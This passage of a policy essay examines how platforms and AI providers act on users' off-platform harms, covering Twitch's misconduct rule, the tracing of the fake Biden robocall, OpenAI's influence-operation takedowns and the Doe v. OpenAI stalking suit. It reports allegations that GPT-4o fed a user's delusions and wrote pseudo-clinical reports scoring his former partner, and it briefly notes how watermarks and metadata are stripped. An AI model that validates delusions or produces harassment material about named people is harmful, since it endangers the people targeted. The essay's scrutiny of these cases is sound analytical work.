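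The man who asks about fertilisers has publicly written that he wants to blow up a building, and those posts affect how far the provider can trust him with its answers. His case is closer to that of the federal employee with convictions for assault and theft than to any of the pupils' cases, because her managers could explain what she might do with the access they gave her. The provider would likewise need to connect his posts with something it could reasonably expect him to do with the answers, or it would be acting on undifferentiated fear. It could not make that connection if he had only posted repellent opinions about the building's owners.

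Even when off-premises conduct has a good enough link to a school or employer, people may not know they can be punished for it. According to Shipman & Goodwin's *Second Circuit Finds School District Was Not Justified in Disciplining Student*, Connecticut lets schools punish off-campus conduct only if it breaks a policy they have publicised and seriously disrupts education. An AI provider can publish such a policy far more easily than it can prove disruption. The streaming platform Twitch has published one covering its users' conduct elsewhere.

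## Twitch's rule on misconduct off Twitch

Twitch is a live video service owned by Amazon. Streamers broadcast themselves, often while playing a game, and viewers respond in a chat. In April 2021 the company announced that it would ban users for certain serious offences even if they had committed them entirely off Twitch. *The new frontier of platform policy* (Marinett, 2021), a case study of the rule, reports that Twitch's chief operating officer, Sara Clemens, said she knew of no other platform with a similar policy. Twitch also described how it would investigate, which few companies have done.

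### The accusations of June 2020

In 2018, Twitch added one line to its guidelines saying it might act against hateful conduct or harassment outside Twitch if the target was a Twitch user. Marinett found that users could not tell from this line when or how Twitch would step in.

In June 2020, hundreds of people went on Twitter to accuse streamers and others connected with Twitch of abuse, from bullying to rape. A gamer catalogued about 420 accusations, according to *Community-based policing and emerging informal systems of justice* (Willis, Clayden and Polley, 2026). About 250 of them appeared in the first 48 hours. Willis and colleagues studied 150 of these and found that the accusers had much the same aims as the formal justice system, such as deterring abusers and protecting other people.

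Many of the incidents had happened away from Twitch, but according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, many of the people involved had met through Twitch or accused popular streamers of using their position to harass others. Streamers stopped broadcasting for 24 hours to protest what they saw as Twitch's failure to act. Twitch promised permanent suspensions in the most severe cases, but said it needed more information about many incidents because they had taken place elsewhere. It then banned several prominent streamers without saying what it had found.

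In *Twitch answers 6 urgent questions about its off-service misconduct policy*, Twitch later told Inverse that no single incident had prompted the new rule. But while working through that summer's accusations, the company had realised that its old rule was not clear enough.

### Two categories of outside conduct

Twitch's *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* (2021) divides outside conduct into two categories. The first covers conduct related to an incident on Twitch. If a viewer harasses a streamer during a broadcast and continues on Twitter, Twitch can consider the tweets when judging what happened in the broadcast. Twitch said the vast majority of its off-service cases had been of this kind and that it would keep treating them the same way.

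The second category was new. It covers offences that Twitch considers a substantial safety risk to its community, even if no part of them happened on Twitch:

- deadly violence and violent extremism
- terrorist activities or recruiting
- explicit or credible threats of mass violence
- leading or belonging to a known hate group
- sexual assault, or acting as an accomplice to it
- sexual exploitation of children
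- acts that put Twitch users in direct physical danger, such as a threat to attack people at one of its events
- threats against the company or its staff, if they are explicit or credible

Users could treat Twitch's list of offences as closed until Twitch chose to lengthen it. Although Twitch called the listed offences "examples", which might suggest that others could count, it said it could not investigate conduct outside these categories if it happened entirely off Twitch. It also told Inverse that it would enforce only against the listed behaviours.

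GamesIndustry.biz's *Twitch to punish misconduct that happens outside of Twitch* reported that the rule applies even if the victim is not a Twitch user and the offender was not one at the time of the offence. Twitch reasons that people who commit such offences are more likely to break its rules or endanger its users later. US federal agencies presume something similar about employees who commit the most serious misconduct off duty.

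### How Twitch investigates

Twitch called investigations of misconduct off its platform "vastly more complex" than its ordinary ones. The company already has the relevant data when somebody breaks a rule during a broadcast, but it has none about an assault at a hotel and must rely on the police, other services and the people involved. Its investigators must also first establish whether an alleged assault happened, while a moderator reviewing a hateful message only has to decide whether it breaks the rules.

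Anyone can send a report to a dedicated email address. A small internal team, which also handles Twitch's dealings with the police, examines it with help from an outside law firm that specialises in workplace and campus investigations. Twitch has not named the firm. Twitch said that most cases would probably start with an email, but that it might also open one because of a news or police report (Abril, 2021, *Twitch may now ban users for 'severe misconduct'*).

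The investigators look for a preponderance of evidence, enough to make it more likely than not that the person committed the offence. American civil courts use the same standard, which is much lower than the criminal one. If the evidence in each of ten cases made guilt 60 per cent likely, Twitch could ban all ten users, and about four would probably be innocent. Marinett points out that courts make up for the low standard with strict procedures and a right of appeal. Twitch allows appeals too, but he could not find out how it decides them.

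Twitch promised other protections for the accused. It takes no action against an account until the investigation is complete, and it suspends people who send large numbers of frivolous reports or encourage others to send fake ones. Its current *Community Guidelines* set fairly demanding rules on evidence. Twitch accepts material the offender uploaded, or a report from the victim with appropriate evidence. It generally rejects screenshots from people who were not directly involved, since they are easy to fake, unless other evidence supports them or its investigators confirm they are authentic.

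### Objections to the rule, and Twitch's replies

Some critics worry about companies punishing people for their private lives. The journalist Casey Newton joked about a "social credit score" that would follow people around the web, and Marinett thinks the joke raises a serious question. If many platforms adopted such rules, one finding of misconduct could shut a person out of much of public life. He also notes that banning someone for an outside offence does not undo the offence, while deleting a hateful post stops more people from seeing it. The ban therefore needs another justification, such as deterring misconduct or keeping the offender away from future victims.

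Twitch replies that it chose only the offences with the greatest potential to harm its community. This is convincing for sexual assault and the grooming of children, because a streamer can easily meet new victims through his audience, but less so for membership of a hate group, which need not involve harming anybody. Inverse also pointed out that nobody outside Twitch knew what made a hate group "known". Many of the people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021 did not formally belong to any group.

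Another objection is that a streaming company should not decide who committed a crime. In September 2020, before the new rule, Twitch indefinitely suspended a professional fighting-game player who had apologised after being accused of a sexual relationship with a minor. The next month he retracted the apology and said he had been the victim of a sexual assault, not the perpetrator. Marinett uses the case to ask what a company should do when someone withdraws a confession, and what evidence could then justify restoring the account. Twitch did not comment on the suspension or on the appeal the player said he had filed.

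Twitch hired the law firm partly to meet this objection, and it urges people to report crimes to the authorities first. But it does not wait for the courts, and there is good reason not to. A trial can take years, and a streamer could abuse more viewers in the meantime. A company that acts before a verdict will sometimes be wrong, but it can reduce the damage by hearing the accused and being ready to reverse its decision.

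The rule's secrecy makes both of these harder to check. *Twitch Clamps Down on Hateful/Harassing Conduct*, written by lawyers for IP & Media Law Updates, warned that a ban might take users by surprise because they could not find out whether somebody had reported them. Twitch had said it would sometimes tell the people involved about an investigation, but perhaps not if the conduct was illegal and a warning might lead someone to destroy evidence. Since nearly everything on the list is a crime, that exception could cover most cases.

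Twitch tells the parties the outcome but, to protect their privacy, publishes nothing. Privacy is a good reason to keep individual findings secret, especially in cases of sexual assault, but not to keep the procedure secret. Twitch told a reporter that people under investigation would have a chance to respond, yet Marinett found no such promise in the announcement or the policy. Twitch could have included one without identifying anybody.

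Outsiders may also treat a secret decision as a verdict. While the fighting-game player's appeal was pending, a well-known member of his community, who had no idea what evidence Twitch had seen, said that if Twitch lifted the ban, it must have found enough evidence to do so.

### The rule since 2021

Clemens told Reuters that the list was "incremental by design" (*As tech faces a reckoning, what you do offline can get you banned*, 2021). In October 2023 Twitch added doxxing (publishing someone's home address or similar private details) and swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home). Tubefilter (2023) noted that Twitch had long banned both on its own service, but it could now act when a user did them elsewhere.

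By December 2025 Twitch had expanded the list from eight entries to eleven, adding doxxing, swatting and "persistent misinformation superspreaders". It had also extended the entry on hate groups to their sponsors. In 2021 Twitch said it had given priority to offences that posed "an immediate physical safety threat". Doxxing and swatting fit that purpose because both can put people in physical danger. Misinformation fits it less well, because a false claim about an election that has already been counted rarely poses such a threat. People who feared that the list would spread to matters of opinion therefore had some reason for concern.

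The *Community Guidelines* also exempt outside content created before 5 March 2018. Twitch may spare or reinstate someone who offended in the distant past, has gone through a trusted form of rehabilitation such as a prison sentence, and no longer appears dangerous. It allows no appeal for particularly egregious offences that put users in physical danger.

Twitch also promises not to "actively monitor other websites or services" for violations. But according to its *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code on disinformation, staff watch social media for "potential bad actors proclaiming a move to Twitch", particularly after larger services have removed them. This is much less intrusive than searching through every user's past, but a reader of the guidelines would not expect it.

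There are few figures on how often Twitch uses the rule. Twitch's transparency report for 2020 counted more than 1.1 million warnings and suspensions in the second half of the year but, according to Marinett, did not mention outside conduct. The March 2026 report gives a figure for one entry on the list, persistent misinformation, which Twitch judges by behaviour both on and off its platform. Twitch indefinitely suspended one account for this in 2025. Over the same year it acted against an average of more than 7.5 million fake or automated accounts a month. The single suspension suggests that Twitch has used this entry with restraint, but it is little evidence of how Twitch uses the entries on violence and sexual abuse.

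### Wider and narrower rules elsewhere

Airbnb goes further than Twitch in looking for offenders. It bans members of terrorist, criminal and violent racist groups, and its *An update on our work to uphold our Community Standards* describes how it finds them. In 2019 somebody leaked the email addresses of members of Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum. Airbnb compared the addresses with its records and acted on more than 60 accounts. After the attack on the Capitol, it checked whether people named by the police or the press had accounts, and removed more than 130 people.

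Such searches need staff and can lapse without outsiders noticing. A former contractor alleged that Airbnb dissolved the team responsible in 2023 and that removals almost stopped. Airbnb called the complaint "baseless" and said it had strengthened the team, according to Skift.

Discord, a chat service, has a narrower rule. Its *Off-Platform Behaviors Policy Explainer* limits the rule to conduct that physically harms people or risks doing so. The company acts only if it has "high confidence" both that the conduct took place and that it can link the conduct to a particular account. This sounds stricter than Twitch's preponderance standard. It also separates two questions that are easy to confuse, since proof of a crime is of little use if the account belongs to someone else with the same name.

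Patreon, which fans use to pay artists and other creators, focuses on outside activity that involves its own service. For instance, a creator may not use a Patreon page as a front to collect money for a banned business elsewhere. The same policy forbids steering fans to other shops to avoid Patreon's fees, so it protects the company's income as well as the public. Patreon's rule is the closest of these four to what an AI provider would need for the false demand letter, because it covers people who use the service to do harm elsewhere.

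### A community and its strangers

Twitch can defend banning someone for an assault in a hotel because its users also meet in person. They talk regularly in chat, some become friends or lovers, and many travel to its convention, TwitchCon. In 2025 somebody assaulted the streamer Emiru there, and Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, apologised for lapses in security (PC Gamer, *Twitch CEO Dan Clancy apologizes for TwitchCon assault of Emiru*). A man who has attacked women elsewhere is a danger to other users if Twitch lets him build an audience, even if his earlier victims had no connection to Twitch.

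If the same man uses a chatbot to plan his meals, he does not meet its other users. Banning him would protect someone only if he might otherwise use the model to find or deceive another victim. An AI provider that copied Twitch's list would ban some people without making anyone safer. It would also let the man with the demand letter keep his account, because the list does not include fraud.

His victim would also have trouble reporting him. Someone abused by a streamer usually knows who the streamer is and can write to Twitch. The elderly neighbour has only a letter from a firm that does not exist, and may be unable to tell from it that a model wrote it or which company made the model.

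## Tracing outputs to accounts: the fake Biden call and influence campaigns

Before a provider can ban the man who sent the false demand letter, it has to establish that its own model wrote the letter and then find the account that requested it. This process is called attribution. In January 2024 investigators traced the cloned voice in the fake Biden call to ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company, which reportedly found the account responsible. In August 2026 OpenAI described an investigation that mostly worked in the opposite direction, starting with a group of ChatGPT accounts and tracing the posts, channels and website their owners were promoting.

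### From a phone recording to a voice generator

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call with a fake recording of President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they could not vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who knew nothing about the calls and was trying to get people to write Biden's name on the ballot. A contractor placed 9,581 calls, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) issued by the FCC, the US telecoms regulator.

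Journalists soon concluded that the voice was synthetic, but they could not tell which program had made it. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, tried to find out. Its chief executive explained the method four days after the calls (Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*):

1. Pindrop removed silence, noise and music from the 39-second recording and reduced the sound to telephone quality.
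2. Its software measured features of the sound's frequencies and timing. A neural network turned these into a "fakeprint", a set of numbers that captures traces of machine-made speech.
3. The software scored 155 segments, each a quarter of a second long, from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). The score fell below Pindrop's threshold of 0.3 after two seconds and stayed there.
4. Pindrop compared the recording's traces with those of 122 text-to-speech systems, which turn written words into a voice.

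Pindrop found a 99 per cent likelihood that the voice came from "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components". Two companies using the same components may leave similar traces, so this finding does not point to ElevenLabs alone. The traces were strong in words with hissing sounds, such as "preference", and in sentences Biden had probably never spoken, such as the instruction to press two to avoid further calls. They were weak in one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey".

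ElevenLabs offers a tool that estimates how likely it is that its own system made a recording. Bloomberg's reporters got a likelihood of 2 per cent for the phone recording and 84 per cent for the version Pindrop had cleaned (Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*). A moderator in ElevenLabs' support channel explained that the tool worked only on the raw audio file. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have wrongly ruled out ElevenLabs as the source.

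### What happened to the people behind the call

Pindrop could identify the system used but not the customer, who could be found only through ElevenLabs' own records. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that ElevenLabs had traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account. The company would not comment on specific incidents, so outsiders do not know how it did this. It had useful records, since customers had to pay by credit card to clone a voice. A text-to-speech company also receives the script in writing, and if it keeps the script, it can search for the words of a suspicious call.

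A month later, Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, came forward to say he had made the recording. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) reports that making it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. He showed reporters a message from ElevenLabs closing his account for "unusual activity". His admission supports the attribution more strongly than Pindrop's percentage does.

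Carpenter said he had not known how his client would use the audio. The client, Steve Kramer, was a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips's rival campaign, though NBC News found no evidence that the campaign had directed him. Kramer wrote the script, paid Carpenter $150 through his father, chose the false caller ID and hired Voice Broadcasting to place the calls. He told Carpenter that nobody could trace a call with a false number.

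He was wrong, and the authorities did not need ElevenLabs to find him. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the company that had put some of the fake Biden calls on the network. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer, Life named Voice Broadcasting, and Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. It set a base penalty of $1,000 a call, doubled that because his conduct was so serious, and applied it to the 3,000 calls it had verified. Kramer would have committed the same violation if a human impersonator had read the script. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

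New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. His defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, and that the message never named Biden. Kramer also said he would not pay the federal fine (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

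Voters had more success in a civil case. The League of Women Voters and three individual voters sued Kramer and the three companies in federal court. The companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so the court entered a default judgment against him. It awarded the three voters damages and permanently barred him from intimidating voters with deceptive robocalls.

The account ban did little compared with these proceedings. ElevenLabs reportedly imposed it on 26 January, three days after the vote, and it affected Carpenter, not the man who had planned the calls. Carpenter was also able to use ElevenLabs again to show NBC News how he had made the clone, this time with a reporter's voice.

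The ban had some value because it came eight months before the FCC's fine and applied to Carpenter, whom neither the FCC nor the League tried to punish. But ElevenLabs' records could have been more useful. A name and a credit card number could have led investigators to Carpenter within days, and his messages would have led them to Kramer. Bloomberg could not establish whether the company gave the card details to the New Hampshire authorities.

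### Detectors, watermarks, signed metadata and logs

The Biden recording was an easy case in some respects, because everyone knew it was fake, it was long enough to analyse, and a well-funded company wanted to demonstrate its software on it. Even so, when PolitiFact ran the call through four detection tools in 2024, Subrahmanian, one of the experts it consulted, advised, "You cannot rely on audio deepfake detectors today". Detectors also have to keep up with new generators. Pindrop compared the Biden call with 122 systems in January 2024, and was comparing recordings with more than 350 by the time it analysed a fake of Kamala Harris later that year.

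In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Balasubramaniyan said his company's software was over 99 per cent accurate, and 90 per cent accurate on previously unseen voice systems. These figures come from a vendor and predate today's voice systems, but they help show how even a very good detector would perform at scale.

Suppose a provider checks a million recordings from the web, 10,000 of them made by its own system, using a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time both for those recordings and for the rest. The detector will flag 9,900 recordings correctly and another 9,900 wrongly, so half of its flags will be wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy, it will flag 9,000 correctly and 99,000 wrongly, so only one flag in twelve will be right. A detector is much safer for checking one recording that people already have reason to suspect than for searching through everyone's.

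Written text gives a detector less evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI withdrew its tool for recognising AI-written text because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, the tool caught only 26 per cent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. Detection has since become harder in one respect, because better models produce fewer of the odd phrases that used to give machine text away. A detector's result would be a poor reason to ban anyone over the elderly neighbour's demand letter, because the letter is only a page long and imitates a type of document that already sounds formulaic.

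A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the provider adds the signal deliberately. A model can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key, and a program with the key can later check whether those words appear more often than chance would predict. In images or sound, the watermark is a pattern too faint for people to notice. The text check is less reliable on a short letter, which has few words to count, and a user can weaken the pattern by rewriting or translating the text. A user who runs a downloadable model can usually turn the watermark off. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a person made something, and one that survives normally identifies the system but not the account.

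Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, with details such as which program made the file and when. In systems such as C2PA, an industry standard, the program signs the record cryptographically so that anyone can check whether the record has been altered. Signed metadata is good at proving where an intact file came from, but it is very easy to defeat. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, some websites strip the record from uploads, and a phone call carries only the sound. Balasubramaniyan told Bloomberg that lost metadata was one reason the Biden recording was hard to analyse.

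Of these tools, only stored logs routinely lead to an account. If the neighbour forwards the letter to the right provider, staff can search for a distinctive sentence and find the chat in which the model wrote it. This works best if the man copied the text unchanged and the provider has not yet deleted the chat. Some providers also let business customers opt out of chat storage entirely. A log identifies only an account, which several people may share or a criminal may have accessed with a stolen password.

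If the neighbour cannot tell which provider to ask, he could write to all of them, but each would have to search private chats at a stranger's request, and all but one would find nothing. Criminals can make tracing harder by splitting the work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for videos, apparently for use with other companies' models. OpenAI could find the instructions in its logs, but it would have had to look elsewhere for the finished videos.

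### A think tank with borrowed scholars

OpenAI has regularly published reports on the misuse it finds. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published on 25 August 2026, describes a group of accounts, since banned, that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The inquiry began with AI-generated social media posts. OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, where it does not offer its services. Their users wrote prompts in Russian, connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the author was Russian.

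Investigators found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from accounts that looked like ordinary people's but did little except share the institute's articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to write replies to real writers on Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute.

OpenAI also linked the same ChatGPT accounts to activity beyond the institute. One operator wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at audiences in five countries and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of their activity. One of these channels posed as an American news outlet and promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

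The posts also linked to the institute's website, where OpenAI's models had written none of the articles. OpenAI's staff checked a sample of 36 articles that the site associated with its experts and found that 34 were copies. The site attributed an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry whose name resembles that of Kate Hooper, one of the article's real authors. Another article called Germany's last three-party government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages, so somebody had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language.

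The website also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and disparaged Western countries. OpenAI considered the index the operation's most notable feature and said it had not previously disrupted a Russian operation this elaborate.

OpenAI made more modest claims about the audience. Typical posts got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had more, generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though follower counts don't measure how many people read or believed the posts. OpenAI placed the operation near the bottom of the third level on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and rates influence operations by how far they spread. That rating means the operation appeared on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

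OpenAI's evidence was a mixture of things anyone could look up and things only the company could see:

| Finding | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The website copied articles | The site and the original publications | Anyone |
| Social media accounts promoted the institute | Public posts | Anyone, while the posts stay online |
| ChatGPT wrote the posts | Stored chats | OpenAI |
| The users asked ChatGPT to hide that they were Russian | Stored chats | OpenAI |
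| Similar activity took place on Facebook and Instagram | Public posts and account data | Meta, and outsiders in part |

OpenAI did not claim to know who controlled the institute. It found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. OpenAI was right to draw no conclusion about control, because ChatGPT logs can show who promoted an organisation but not necessarily who runs it.

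### What the ban could stop

The ban took away a tool the operators used to write fluent English and German posts, at least until they found a replacement. They had already got around OpenAI's restriction on Russian users once. OpenAI could not delete posts on other companies' services, close the Telegram channels or take down the website.

About a week after OpenAI published its findings, the site was still online and adding material (Brandt, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*). But after reviewing information that OpenAI shared, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, which OpenAI could not have done alone. Meta also reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites.

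Public exposure also helped people whose names the institute had used. Brandt, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that the institute listed at least three current or former council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Readers who come across the institute's website can now find these denials.

OpenAI had a simpler problem in August with scammers in Poipet, a Cambodian city known for compounds where criminals force people to commit fraud. After a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI found accounts that had used ChatGPT for romance scams, fake investments and false police investigations. Some also kept records of workers' debts and fines. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts, made new ones harder to open and gave its findings to the authorities. Victims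 had lost money, police could investigate without relying on OpenAI's judgment, and nobody had to decide whether an opinion was legitimate.

### A private judge of political speech

The Burke Institute's posts are a harder case, because most democracies allow people to criticise Ukraine or call for better relations with Russia. OpenAI objected to the operators' deception about who they were and where they were writing from. But the company chose which accounts to investigate, decided they belonged to a covert campaign, banned them and announced its conclusion. It describes no review by a court or other independent body at any stage.

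The institute does not make a very good case for itself. It told the French newspaper Le Monde, which had reported OpenAI's findings, that it "strongly rejects" the suggestion that it is linked to foreign information operations. According to The Jerusalem Post, it also says its library has "full source attribution", a claim anyone can check against the copied articles. But neither the institute nor the journalists who reported the story could see the chats, so if OpenAI had misread them, the institute could not have shown it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, was careful to say that OpenAI "claims" the accounts are linked to a pro-Russian operation.

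A company may also have a stake in the argument it is policing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China. Some of the activity aimed to turn Americans against AI data centres, which OpenAI needs in order to grow. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Even if the findings are accurate, people who oppose a data centre near their homes have reason to want somebody other than OpenAI to confirm them, especially if its supporters use the report to dismiss local opposition as foreign propaganda.

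The best reply is that only OpenAI could have found the operation this way. X can see that two accounts posted similar messages, but not that one person in Russia asked a chatbot to write both. Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies have unique insight into such activity and should report on it regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. If OpenAI had ignored what it saw, Meta would have had less information, and the scholars might not have learned that somebody was using their names.

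This is a convincing argument for investigating and for sharing evidence. It is less convincing as a defence of acting without a check, because only OpenAI holds the chats, which also prevents others from correcting it. Outsiders have corrected the public part of its work, which they could do without seeing any account data. In October 2024 OpenAI put an operation at the third level of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged.

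How much a company needs to check its conclusion depends on what it will do with it. OpenAI could have banned the Burke Institute accounts for using its service from Russia, without taking any view of their politics, and a mistaken ban is fairly easy to reverse. A public accusation, however, can harm people who had no part in the deception. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers a separate Russian operation, described by OpenAI in October 2026, in which a fake research centre had hired people in Latin America who apparently did honest research and did not know whom they were working for. Before a provider publicly names an organisation, it could let an independent researcher read the relevant chats in confidence. That would delay publication by a few days, which would matter just before an election but would have mattered little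 for a website that had been online since early 2025.

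## Doe v. OpenAI: a stalking victim asks for a user to be cut off

Jane Doe is the pseudonym of a San Francisco woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. She knew which model had written the documents about her without needing a laboratory to identify it. He had copied her in on his emails to OpenAI, so she also knew his name, the address on his account and what the company had told him. The elderly neighbour with the false demand letter would have none of this information. In Doe's case, OpenAI only had to decide whether to believe her and what to do about it.

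Most of the story comes from Doe's *Complaint* (2026), which contains allegations, not findings by a court. She has not seen the man's chats; she inferred their contents from the documents he sent her. Her *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), signed under penalty of perjury, attaches some of the emails, so OpenAI's own words confirm parts of the timeline.

### Dozens of reports about one woman

The man is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Doe alleges that after months of heavy use of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI retired in February 2026, he believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to get help in July 2025, he replied that ChatGPT now scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

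He also had ChatGPT assess her. According to Doe, it wrote dozens of reports in the style of a clinical evaluation, and he sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. Some referred to a citation style that was supposedly part "Clinical APA", after the American Psychological Association, though no such style exists. The reports humiliated her because other people received them, and would have done her little direct harm if he had kept them to himself.

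Doe argues that OpenAI could have made the model decline to characterise real, named people. But her own emails show that in July she had sent the man a prompt to paste into ChatGPT, asking it to analyse one of his emails for signs of a disturbed mental state, because he trusted the chatbot more than he trusted her. He replied that he had already modified and used an earlier evaluation prompt of hers. A model that refused to assess anyone's mental state from their messages would have refused the prompts she wrote as a worried girlfriend, as well as the requests he made while stalking her.

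### A ban reversed within a day

| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI bans the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and refuses an appeal | OpenAI's emails |
| 29 August | OpenAI restores access and apologises | OpenAI's email |
| 31 August | OpenAI's support staff treat his protests as a login problem | Emails between them |
| About 25 September | He sends Doe a screenshot listing a chat called "Violence list expansion" | Doe's complaint |
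| 13 November | Doe reports him to OpenAI and asks for a permanent ban | Her email |
| 14 November | OpenAI replies that it is reviewing her report | OpenAI's email |
| 15 November to 6 January 2026 | He leaves her three voicemails and sends an encoded message and a text, several of them threatening | Doe's sworn statement |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him, and he faces four felony counts, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon | Doe's court filings |

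OpenAI refused the man's appeal, telling him it had carefully reviewed his account and would consider no further requests. A day later it told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. It did not explain either decision to him. Doe alleges that an automated system banned the account and that a human member of the safety team reversed the ban.

She also argues that his arrest proves the ban was right, but threats and an assault months later do not show that he was asking about weapons in August. One of his files was about "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night", which reflected his theory that mothers with sleep apnoea suffocate their babies in the womb. An automated system might have mistaken such material for plans to kill people. The law professor Eugene Volokh makes a similar guess about a chat called "Fetal suffocation calculation" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court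 Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026). The reviewer may have been right about the weapons, but that would not have settled whether he was harassing anybody.

What the reviewer knew is also unclear. Early in her complaint, Doe says the account the reviewer examined contained the chat about a "violence list". Later she dates the screenshot of that chat to about four weeks after OpenAI restored access, and treats it as a sign that the user was getting worse. The screenshot is therefore weak evidence of what anyone could have read in August. Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer with no stated role in the case, told a reporter that the decision was harder to defend than the model's behaviour because a human had made it "with full information" (Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026)). He assumed that the reviewer had full information,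 which would have to be proved from OpenAI's records.

OpenAI had another chance to notice the problem a few days later. The man begged its Trust and Safety team for a phone call, saying that it was a matter of "life or death" and that he was writing about 215 scientific papers. Doe alleges that he also included a link to a report that scored her by name. The support worker had asked him to check that he was using the right account and to send a screen recording of his login, which would have been a sensible reply to an ordinary customer but not to someone whose ban for mass casualty weapons had just ended.

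### What a victim's report changes

On 13 November, Doe sent a notice to OpenAI's safety and support addresses and copied in the FBI and the San Francisco police. She identified the man as her stalker, gave his email address and described a report that had scored her "31.2 out of 120". She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and keep seven months of his data. The next day a support worker called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" and said the company was reviewing it but, for privacy reasons, could not discuss action against a particular user. She heard nothing more, and her lawyers say the account stayed active until they contacted OpenAI in April.

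A report like Doe's largely removes the usual objection to enforcing rules on off-platform use, which is that the provider would have to monitor everyone. Doe had already seen the harm and could name the account, so OpenAI could have reviewed one user's records for a specific reason without looking at anyone else's chats.

OpenAI still had to judge a stranger's claim. People lie about former partners, and a stalker could use the same address to get his victim's account closed. The man in this case described the relationship as the greatest abuse he had ever suffered, so a support worker with only the emails might have seen two people accusing each other. But OpenAI could check much of what Doe said. It could search its logs for scored reports the account had produced about her and ask the people who received them for copies. The police could confirm that she had gone to them, though not that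 everything she told them was true.

OpenAI could have checked those facts in much less than the five months between her notice and the suspension. It could have stopped the account from generating material about her while it looked into the rest, then heard the man's side before deciding on a permanent ban. If the temporary restriction had turned out to be a mistake, it would have harmed him very little.

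OpenAI's silence towards Doe is partly defensible. If a person who claims to be a victim is really the stalker, confirming that an account exists or has closed could help them find the person they are stalking. But OpenAI could have told her when it finished its review without describing the chats. Twitch is secretive too, but it tells the parties the outcome. Doe could not tell whether OpenAI had rejected her report, lost it or acted on it, and she needed to know that to decide what to do next.

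A ban in November might not have prevented the worst of what followed. The user did not need ChatGPT to leave a voicemail saying that his former girlfriend might not walk away "with your legs intact". Doe alleges in her complaint that he used ChatGPT to convert one death threat into Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, but in her sworn declaration she says only that he sent it in that form. Many free tools can do the same conversion. A ban would have made it harder for him to produce more reports, at least until he moved to another company's model. If Doe is right that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, a ban might also have slowed his decline, though the ban in August had made him frantic.

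### Suspension in April

On 8 April 2026 a criminal court ordered the man's release. It had earlier found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state had not moved him there from jail in time. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers the same day.

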